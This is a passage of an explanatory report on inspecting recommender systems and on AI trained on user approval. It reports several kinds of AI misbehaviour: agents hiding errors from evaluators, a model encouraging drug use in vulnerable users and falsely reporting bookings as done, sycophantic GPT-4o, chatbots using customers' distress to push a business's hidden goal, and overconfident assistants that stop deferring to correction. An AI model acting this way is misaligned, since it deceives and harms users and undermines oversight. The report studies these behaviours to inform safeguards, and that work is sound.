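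When Faverjon and colleagues removed the two political dimensions, the recommended sites became less diverse. Before, users got a mixture of sites that matched their politics and large mainstream ones, and afterwards they got mostly the mainstream ones. Accuracy, the proportion of ten recommended sites that users had in fact shared, fell by between 0.02 for right-leaning users and 0.11 for the far left. The researchers call this drop marginal, but average accuracy across all users was only 0.35 to begin with.

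A regulator that ordered a platform to remove political information could not assume that people's feeds would become more varied. That would depend on what the system recommended instead, which the regulator would have to measure on each platform.

### Deliberate and inadvertent profiling

The GDPR generally prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions, unless the person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, argue that this rule is hard to apply when nobody asked the system to infer politics. They arrange X's systems by how deliberate the profiling is:

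- X's advertising system offered labels that advertisers could use to target or exclude people. The group AI Forensics found that TotalEnergies had excluded people interested in Green politicians.
- Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to posts, has to estimate where each rater stands, because it favours notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful.
- The recommender learned its left-right axis only because politics helps predict whom people will follow.

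X could delete the advertising labels and ask Community Notes raters for consent. The recommender is harder to fix because it has no label to delete or feature to switch off.

They see a legal dilemma. If inadvertent profiling is legal, a company could use the same research methods to find the political axis in its own system, target people with it, and say that it never profiled anyone. If it is illegal, a very large number of AI systems break the law. They think it is probably illegal, since the European Court of Justice has held that the ban also covers data from which sensitive information can be deduced. They add that once researchers can identify the axis, a company can no longer plausibly say it doesn't know about it.

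The dilemma seems less severe if the law is applied to how a company uses the axis. A company that locates the axis in order to sell advertising is deliberately profiling users, whatever its engineers intended when they trained the system. The dilemma remains for an ordinary recommender, which uses the axis every time it ranks accounts. Regulators would need to decide how strong a correlation has to be before the numbers "reveal" an opinion, and neither study proposes a threshold. Both studies also used data from French users of one platform, so the claim that any sufficiently powerful system will learn users' politics is plausible but untested elsewhere.

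### Ways to inspect a platform

Rebuilding a recommender from donated data is only one way to inspect it. The alternatives differ mainly in what they require from the platform.

| Way of inspecting | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paid audit under the Digital Services Act | Documents, staff and systems, which the platform must provide | A yearly fee, which the platform pays |
| Researcher access under Article 40 of the Act | Internal data, once a national regulator approves the project | Applications, delays and secure storage |
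| Data donation | A plug-in or data export from each volunteer | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their data |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Ordinary user accounts | Programming, and repairs when the site changes |
| AI agents | Ordinary user accounts and a language model | The same, plus running the model on every post |
| Collective access requests | Each member's own right of access | Lawyers, and often years in court |

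**Paid audits** have the best access, but the first ones made limited use of it. *Beyond the Checkbox* examined the public audit reports from late 2024 on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Act requires platforms that offer several recommender options to let users choose between them. EY, which audited YouTube, said it had compared recommendations before and after changing the options and found that they had an influence, but did not say how large. In two nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY said that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it could not get enough evidence that the options had worked throughout the period.

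TikTok received a negative conclusion on this point, while the other platforms received positive ones. An auditor that admits what it couldn't test can therefore make its client look worse than one that tested less. The confidential versions of the reports may describe more thorough checks, but the auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. In that field, a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but auditors can't assume the same of a recommender that keeps retraining.

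The audits also covered the Act's ban on using sensitive data to target ads. EY accepted that YouTube's list of targeting options contained no sensitive categories, and that Meta's contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked ads with forbidden keywords. None of these checks would detect an unlabelled axis like the one in X's recommender.

**Researcher access** could in principle provide the real numbers that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had to reconstruct. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, and the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, so researchers can't request data to settle one person's complaint. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The same article requires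 platforms to let qualified researchers use data that is already public, but in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

Publishing code does not replace outside inspection. X released the code for its recommendation system in 2026, but without the trained weights or the data, outsiders can't verify how the system behaves.

**Sock-puppet accounts** need no permission from the platform, which makes them attractive to auditors but also fragile. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits of what influences TikTok's recommendations. The attempt took about nine months of full-time work. One earlier team's code lacked essential parts, and the link to another team's code was dead. TikTok's pages had changed, about a quarter of the videos were now advertisements, and TikTok banned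 20 of the accounts during or after the study.

An earlier study had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. They then used the GDPR to request TikTok's data on their test accounts. The viewing history was almost perfect, but most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok may never have registered them, perhaps because the accounts used the website instead of the app. So it is unclear whether TikTok's recommender had changed or the accounts' follows had not registered. Anyone who runs such an audit should request the accounts' data afterwards, since this takes little effort and can catch this kind of mistake.

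**AI agents** can make test accounts behave less mechanically. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o play 14 invented Americans with different backgrounds and political views on X, just after the 2024 US election. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but many failed verification and 826 ran.

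On average, posts that a classifier labeled toxic were 39% more common in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. For left-leaning characters they were 80% more common, and for right-leaning characters there was no clear difference.

The agents' main advantage is that researchers can change the information X receives about a user without changing how the user behaves. Some accounts shared a character but had a different birth date, a name that suggested another gender, or an internet address in another state. Averaged over all 14 characters, these changes had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. For individual characters, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they went in both directions. If showing an older age adds three points of political content for one group and removes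 three for another, the average is zero, and an audit that reports only averages would miss both effects. Morosini and colleagues treat the individual effects as exploratory because each rests on about 20 accounts or fewer.

The agents also behaved oddly for users, opening the replies to 57% of posts and following an author only 13 times in more than 243,000 decisions. This matters little when comparing two accounts that behave the same way, but it makes the 39% a poor estimate of what real people see.

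Other agents search for the worst case. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built one that learns by trial and error which actions lead TikTok towards a chosen topic. It got TikTok to show twice as much negative content about mental health as in a control experiment. A regulator could use such an agent to find out how much of this content a feed can show, but not how many teenagers see that much.

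**Collective access requests** use the rights that each person already has. Drivers for Uber and Ola took the ride-hailing companies to court in Amsterdam, supported by a union and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. In April 2023 the court of appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour. The court ordered Ola, among other things, to give drivers information about a score that estimated how likely they were to commit fraud. It also found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers had been little more than symbolic.

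The drivers did not get all the information even after winning. Later that year a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully. Pooling drivers' files could still reveal patterns that no driver can see alone, such as whether drivers who decline many trips get higher fraud scores, but the files contain only what the company discloses about drivers who ask. The companies had also argued that the drivers were misusing their right of access by requesting data for other purposes. The court rejected this argument, but the Commission's original Digital Omnibus text would have strengthened it.

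### The inspector's own problems

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their auditors. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years. Within that limit, a firm that wants to keep a large client still has a reason not to annoy it. The Commission could instead choose the auditors and collect the cost from the platforms, which already pay it a yearly fee for supervision. University researchers depend less on the platforms' money, but they often depend on the platforms for data.

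An inspector may also have to make the same inferences it is investigating. Besides its 682 volunteers, the X study covered more than 25,000 other accounts. Their owners had not agreed to take part, but the study analysed their political positions and estimated their age and gender. EU law allows such research under safeguards, and its purpose is very different from advertising, but someone who doesn't want X to infer her politics may not want a university to do it either.

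Using only the volunteers' own statements about their politics would have avoided this, but there were too few volunteers. Even if the labels for 682 people were random, combining 256 numbers to fit them would typically produce a direction that correlates with the labels at about √(256/681) = 0.61. With 8,249 people the figure falls to 0.18, so a real pattern stands out. An inspector who wants to rely on consent therefore needs thousands of donors or a simpler model.

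The problem is worse for platforms. In their essay, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti concede that a platform could hardly repeat their removal procedure without breaking the GDPR, since it would first have to infer its users' politics. They suggest that platforms train recommenders so that their numbers can't be used to predict the politics of known politicians and parties, whose views are public. This doesn't require inferring anything about ordinary users. But they have yet to show that a system that can't identify politicians' politics also can't identify the politics of the people who follow them.

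Donors also take a risk, because a record of what their feed shows them can reveal their politics or health to anyone who obtains it. Volunteers in the X study could withdraw and have their data deleted. When the researchers described each end of the axis, they named only accounts that had more than 50,000 followers and that at least a tenth of the users at that end followed. A plug-in can reduce the risk further by removing names before the data leave the donor's computer. Platforms can also retaliate against the researchers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran a plug-in for donating political ads.

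The people an inspector represents can rarely check the inspector's work. They are in much the same position as a litigant when a court reads a trade secret in private and then decides the case. Publishing an audit's code and data lets other experts repeat it, but publishing everything may expose the people who donated the data.

The researchers could show each donor where the reconstructed model placed them and ask whether it was right. Many donors in the X study had already placed themselves on a left-right scale, so the comparison would be easy. It would measure how often the model is wrong about individuals, which a correlation does not.

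A regulator could test auditors by planting a fault, much as companies should test explanations. It could have a platform prepare a copy of its system in which one recommender option does nothing. An auditor who only checks that the option exists and is easy to reach would approve it.

### An assistant that inspects for its user

AI agents that browse like people could also act on behalf of a single user. Suppose the injured runner installs an assistant that monitors her video feed and warns her when the app has inferred something wrong about her. To flag running videos as a mistake, the assistant needs information about her knee injury, so it must have its own user model. That model could reveal more about her than the app's does if the assistant also reads her messages and calendar.

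The assistant may also make the same mistakes as the app. If it learns about her from the same viewing history, it too will conclude that she likes running and will report no error. If the app has drawn ten wrong conclusions about her and the assistant shares eight of them, it can flag at most two, and its silence about the rest may make her more confident in them. The assistant needs evidence that the app lacks, and the simplest way to get it is to ask her.

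If an AI assistant inspects a user's feed by opening videos from her account to see what comes next, the app may count them as her own viewing and adjust the feed. The assistant could instead experiment on separate accounts with a copy of her history, as Kaplan and colleagues did with cooking videos, but then more accounts would hold her data. She should also consider who made the assistant. Google runs YouTube and Meta runs Instagram, and both companies offer AI assistants, so the same company could run both the feed and the assistant inspecting it.

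A safer assistant would store much less information about her. It could keep a short list on her phone of statements she has confirmed, such as "no running until March" and "likes baking", and count how often the feed contradicts them. She could read the whole list in a minute and correct it when her knee heals. If 40 of her last 200 videos were about running, the assistant would tell her so, show her which ones, and let her decide whether that was a mistake.

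An assistant like this would not notice that the app had inferred her politics, because politics isn't on her list. Even if she added it, one feed would give the assistant little evidence. Finding the political axis in X's recommender required data on what it suggested to hundreds of people.

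## When the system changes the person who is meant to judge it

The assistant on the injured runner's phone can help her only if her own list is a fair record of what she wants. Months of using the feed could change that. The feed learns from what she watches and rates, uses a user model she cannot see, and may alter her tastes through what it shows her. She could end up approving of a feed she would have disliked at the start.

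Suppose a video feed might have found videos a user already liked, or might have gradually got her to like whatever it showed, and she would be satisfied nine times in ten either way. An observer who learns that she is satisfied can't tell from this which happened.

### Why uncertainty makes a machine accept correction

Researchers often model a machine that serves a person as a player in an *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which the person and the machine receive the same payoffs. The payoffs depend on the person's goals, which only she knows, so the machine has to learn her goals by watching what she does.

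*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person overrule it. The machine can act at once, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. The paper proves that if she always chooses what is better for her, waiting is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better if, given the machine's information, the action could either help or harm her.

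Suppose a travel assistant could book a non-refundable 6 a.m. flight. It estimates a 70% chance that booking the flight is worth $40 to the user and a 30% chance that it would cost her $60, perhaps because she can't reach the airport that early. Booking at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = $10 on average, and doing nothing is worth $0. If the assistant asks first, she accepts the flight only if it suits her, so asking is worth 0.7 × 40 = $28 on average.

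Asking is still worthwhile if she makes some mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 60 = $23.40. But if the assistant has wrongly become 99% sure that the flight suits her, it estimates that booking at once is worth $39 and asking about $35.60, so it books without asking. If the true chance is still 70%, she ends up $13.40 worse off on average than if it had asked.

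The user can't see that the assistant is 99% confident in what it has inferred about her tastes. She notices only that it has stopped asking, which would also happen if it had learned her tastes well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. A page that shows users what a system has inferred should therefore also show how confident the system is. The developer should check that this confidence is justified, meaning that about one in a hundred of the inferences it holds with 99% confidence turns out to be wrong.

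A machine should not always accept correction. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Giving a person more information can also make a machine defer to them less, as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes.

Most work on assistance games is theoretical. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, which helps a player in Minecraft, as the first approach that scales to complex problems. Chatbot companies mostly rely on people's ratings instead.

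### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when those people see only part of what the model did.

Their main theorem covers cases where the behaviour that looks best to the person is not the best for her, and the best behaviour does not look best. If what she sees is fully determined by what happened, RLHF with unlimited feedback then produces at least one of two faults:

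- *Deceptive inflation*: she overestimates the results by more than she would have with the best behaviour, and the system looks better to her.
- *Overjustification*: she underestimates the results by less, but the system achieves this at the cost of worse results.

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software for someone who sees only a log. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to her, a failure with an error message −2, and a failure with the message hidden −3, because she needs longer to find the problem. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is blank, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent didn't try and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so she values a blank log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 on average.

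| Behaviour | True average value | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on the evaluator's comparisons would produce an agent that hides errors. More suspicion would prevent this only if she thought that more than two-thirds of blank logs meant a hidden failure.

Overjustification is a less obvious fault. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

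A developer who knows how people interpret what they see can correct for some of this. In four small tests, the ordinary method never found the best behaviour, while a method that took the person's limited view into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback was not enough to identify what the person wanted.

Hidden inferences have the same problem. Even if the Lisbon traveller would object strongly to being taken for poor, the assistant can't learn that from her ratings of the flight.

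### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

An assistant may have a reason to hide information even when it completely shares the person's goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as interference if it gives the person less information than another action that would otherwise have the same effect.

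In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks which versions of a program are available, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it can't tell her, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The researchers proved that when the assistant can communicate freely, there is always a best solution in which it hides nothing.

An assistant might also mislead someone to find out what she likes. Suppose a user is choosing between two similar computers, and the assistant makes one look like a different type. Her choice reveals which type she prefers, and this helps the assistant choose for her later. It doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preferences.

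People's mistakes can give an assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values. A short summary shows only which setting is better, so a user who reads it values that setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error in which people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. If the user picks an option she values at v over one she values at 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)), she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The difference is small, but an assistant that chose whatever gave her the best average result would withhold the manual.

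ChatGPT's memory summary could be this kind of helpful filter, but users can't tell whether an omission serves them or the company. Knowing the rule for what gets left out would help them. In the software example, a user who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. A company could therefore publish its rule and let users open the unfiltered record.

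### Which preferences should count?

All these models assume that the person's goals stay the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and ask how to judge a system that can change what people want.

Suppose a user values topic A at 0.6 and topic B at 0.4. Her feed shows her only B for ten weeks, and after the first four weeks she values B at 0.9 and A at 0.1. By her later preferences, the feed scored 10 × 0.9 = 9 points, and a feed showing only A would have scored 1. By her earlier preferences, the B feed scored 4 and the A feed would have scored 6. Both sets of preferences are hers, but the feed she saw was better than the alternative only by the later set.

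We can't tell from the numbers which set of preferences should count. Most people would trust her earlier preferences if B is conspiracy videos, but they would probably trust the later ones if B is cooking lessons that a nervous beginner came to love.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table applies them to a choice between showing only A and showing only B. In this example, her tastes change only if she sees B every week, and without the feed she would have spent six weeks on A and four on B.

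| Preferences that count | Choice | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | B (7 points to 6) | Rewards the system for making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | B (9 to 6) | Ignores whatever she objected to along the way |
| Those she had at the start | A (6 to 4) | Can hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | A | Gives up on any improvement the system could bring |
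| Those she has at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | A | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Those she has now, counting only immediate satisfaction | A | Ignores later harm |
| Those that somebody has picked as the right ones | Depends on who picks | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must prefer the system to no system | Neither | May rule out every action |

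Both feeds fail the last standard because the mixture she would have chosen herself scores 5.2 by her earlier preferences and 4.2 by her later ones. More of B lowers the first score, and more of A lowers the second. A feed could pass only if it kept her mixture and showed better posts within each topic.

Judging a system by a person's starting preferences does not stop it from changing that person. Carroll and colleagues describe a man named Derek who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him miserable.

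They argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to the standard in the top row, while ordinary RLHF resembles judging by her final preferences. Both favour B in this example.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't fully solve the problem. A feed that plans six weeks ahead would choose A (3.6 points to 3.4), and one that plans seven weeks ahead would choose B (4.3 to 4.2), because the change in her tastes then has time to raise B's total. But planning only a short way ahead encourages clickbait, which gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later.

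Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A company can still use the disagreement between the standards. It could score its feed once by users' earlier preferences and once by their later ones, then investigate the topics where the two scores differ.

### What X's feed did to political views

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of influence on real users in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed that showed only posts from accounts they followed. The researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned active American users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three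 quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to change feeds and people who stayed on the one they already used:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
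| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither change detectably affected which party people supported, how much they disliked the other side, or their wellbeing.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to changes in whom people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, and users who saw its suggestions began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after switching the algorithm off, so its earlier recommendations still affected their chronological feeds. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X's recommender also represents users' political positions, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether this contributed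 to the effect.

The experiment did not switch the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, so we can only infer that the effect persists. The 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it over the default, and they may react differently from other users. But a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect from switching the algorithmic feed off, because that part of the experiment had 3,759 people.

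A user who turns off personalisation to find out whether it has changed her may notice no difference and wrongly conclude that it has not. A company that judged X's algorithm by how much people used the platform would count it as a success.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, looked for similar changes in people who use chatbots. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a survey they had filled in, and the control group's had no personal information.

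In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to these trends. Without the control group, the researchers could easily have credited personalisation with changes that came from repeated use.

People whose chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations revealed personal details at a rate that grew faster than the control group's, but they did not rate their own disclosure any higher. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, asking people whether a chatbot has changed their behaviour could miss a change that is visible in their messages.

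After the study, people in the control group and the group with conversation summaries were less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot used the survey profile showed no such drop. So the effects of personalisation depend on how the developer builds it, and they are not always harmful.

Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of talking to one from the effect of answering the same questions every day. The study also lasted only five days, while people use these products for months.

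### Training on users' approval

Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

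Common tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of its training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

These users were simulated, but a milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which weakened the main training signal. Some testers had thought the model seemed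 slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that positive ratings from users persuaded OpenAI to launch it.

A business can also get a chatbot to exploit customers without any further training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without special instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline secretly instructed it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

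Of the 15 models tested, 14 pushed the option the business wanted, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed that option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

Customers may approve of advice that leads them to worse choices. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

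### Checks that do not rest on current approval

One alternative is to ask people for their judgement later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Waiting works well when people learn the facts in the meantime. A traveller who thanked the chatbot for a booking will lower her rating when she finds that the hotel has no record of it.

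Waiting is less useful if the system has changed her tastes. In the example with topics A and B, a survey after ten weeks would find a satisfied user who values B at 0.9. The company would also need a record of what she wanted at the start, including which changes she would welcome. A user might write, for example, that she hopes to get into opera and doesn't want to gamble more. She could still overrule the record later, but she would at least see that her preferences had changed. Similarly, comparing a neural decoder with an earlier version can reveal how its user has adapted to it.

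Comparison groups can reveal changes that people don't notice in themselves. Users can't run such a test alone, but a company could give a randomly chosen group of new users no personalisation and compare their views and behaviour with those of other users after several months. The group has to start without personalisation, because the X experiment suggests that switching it off later may not undo its effects. The company would need roughly 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from about 20% to 25%, like the one in views of the Trump investigations.

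Averages can still hide harm to a small group. If a chatbot behaved harmfully in half of its conversations with the most susceptible 2% of users, the overall rate would be only 1%. An inspector who read 100 conversations, each with a different randomly chosen user, would have a 13% chance of seeing none from that group. Testers should therefore sample separately from users who seem lonely, distressed or unusually trusting, although this requires inferring sensitive things about them.

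Evaluators should measure what people do as well as how the model behaves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Companies can also limit what they train a system to maximise. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions. People often give these at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot began saying goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily.

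The researchers had added the score for love reactions to other scores, including one for helpfulness, so a model could make up for a less helpful answer by getting more love reactions. They suggest rewarding love reactions only among answers that already have a high helpfulness score. A company could likewise forbid its sales assistants to use a customer's signs of distress or money trouble as a reason to buy. It would have to test the assistants with customers who disclose such problems, because the filter in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment stopped the lies but led the model to a subtler way of avoiding bad ratings.
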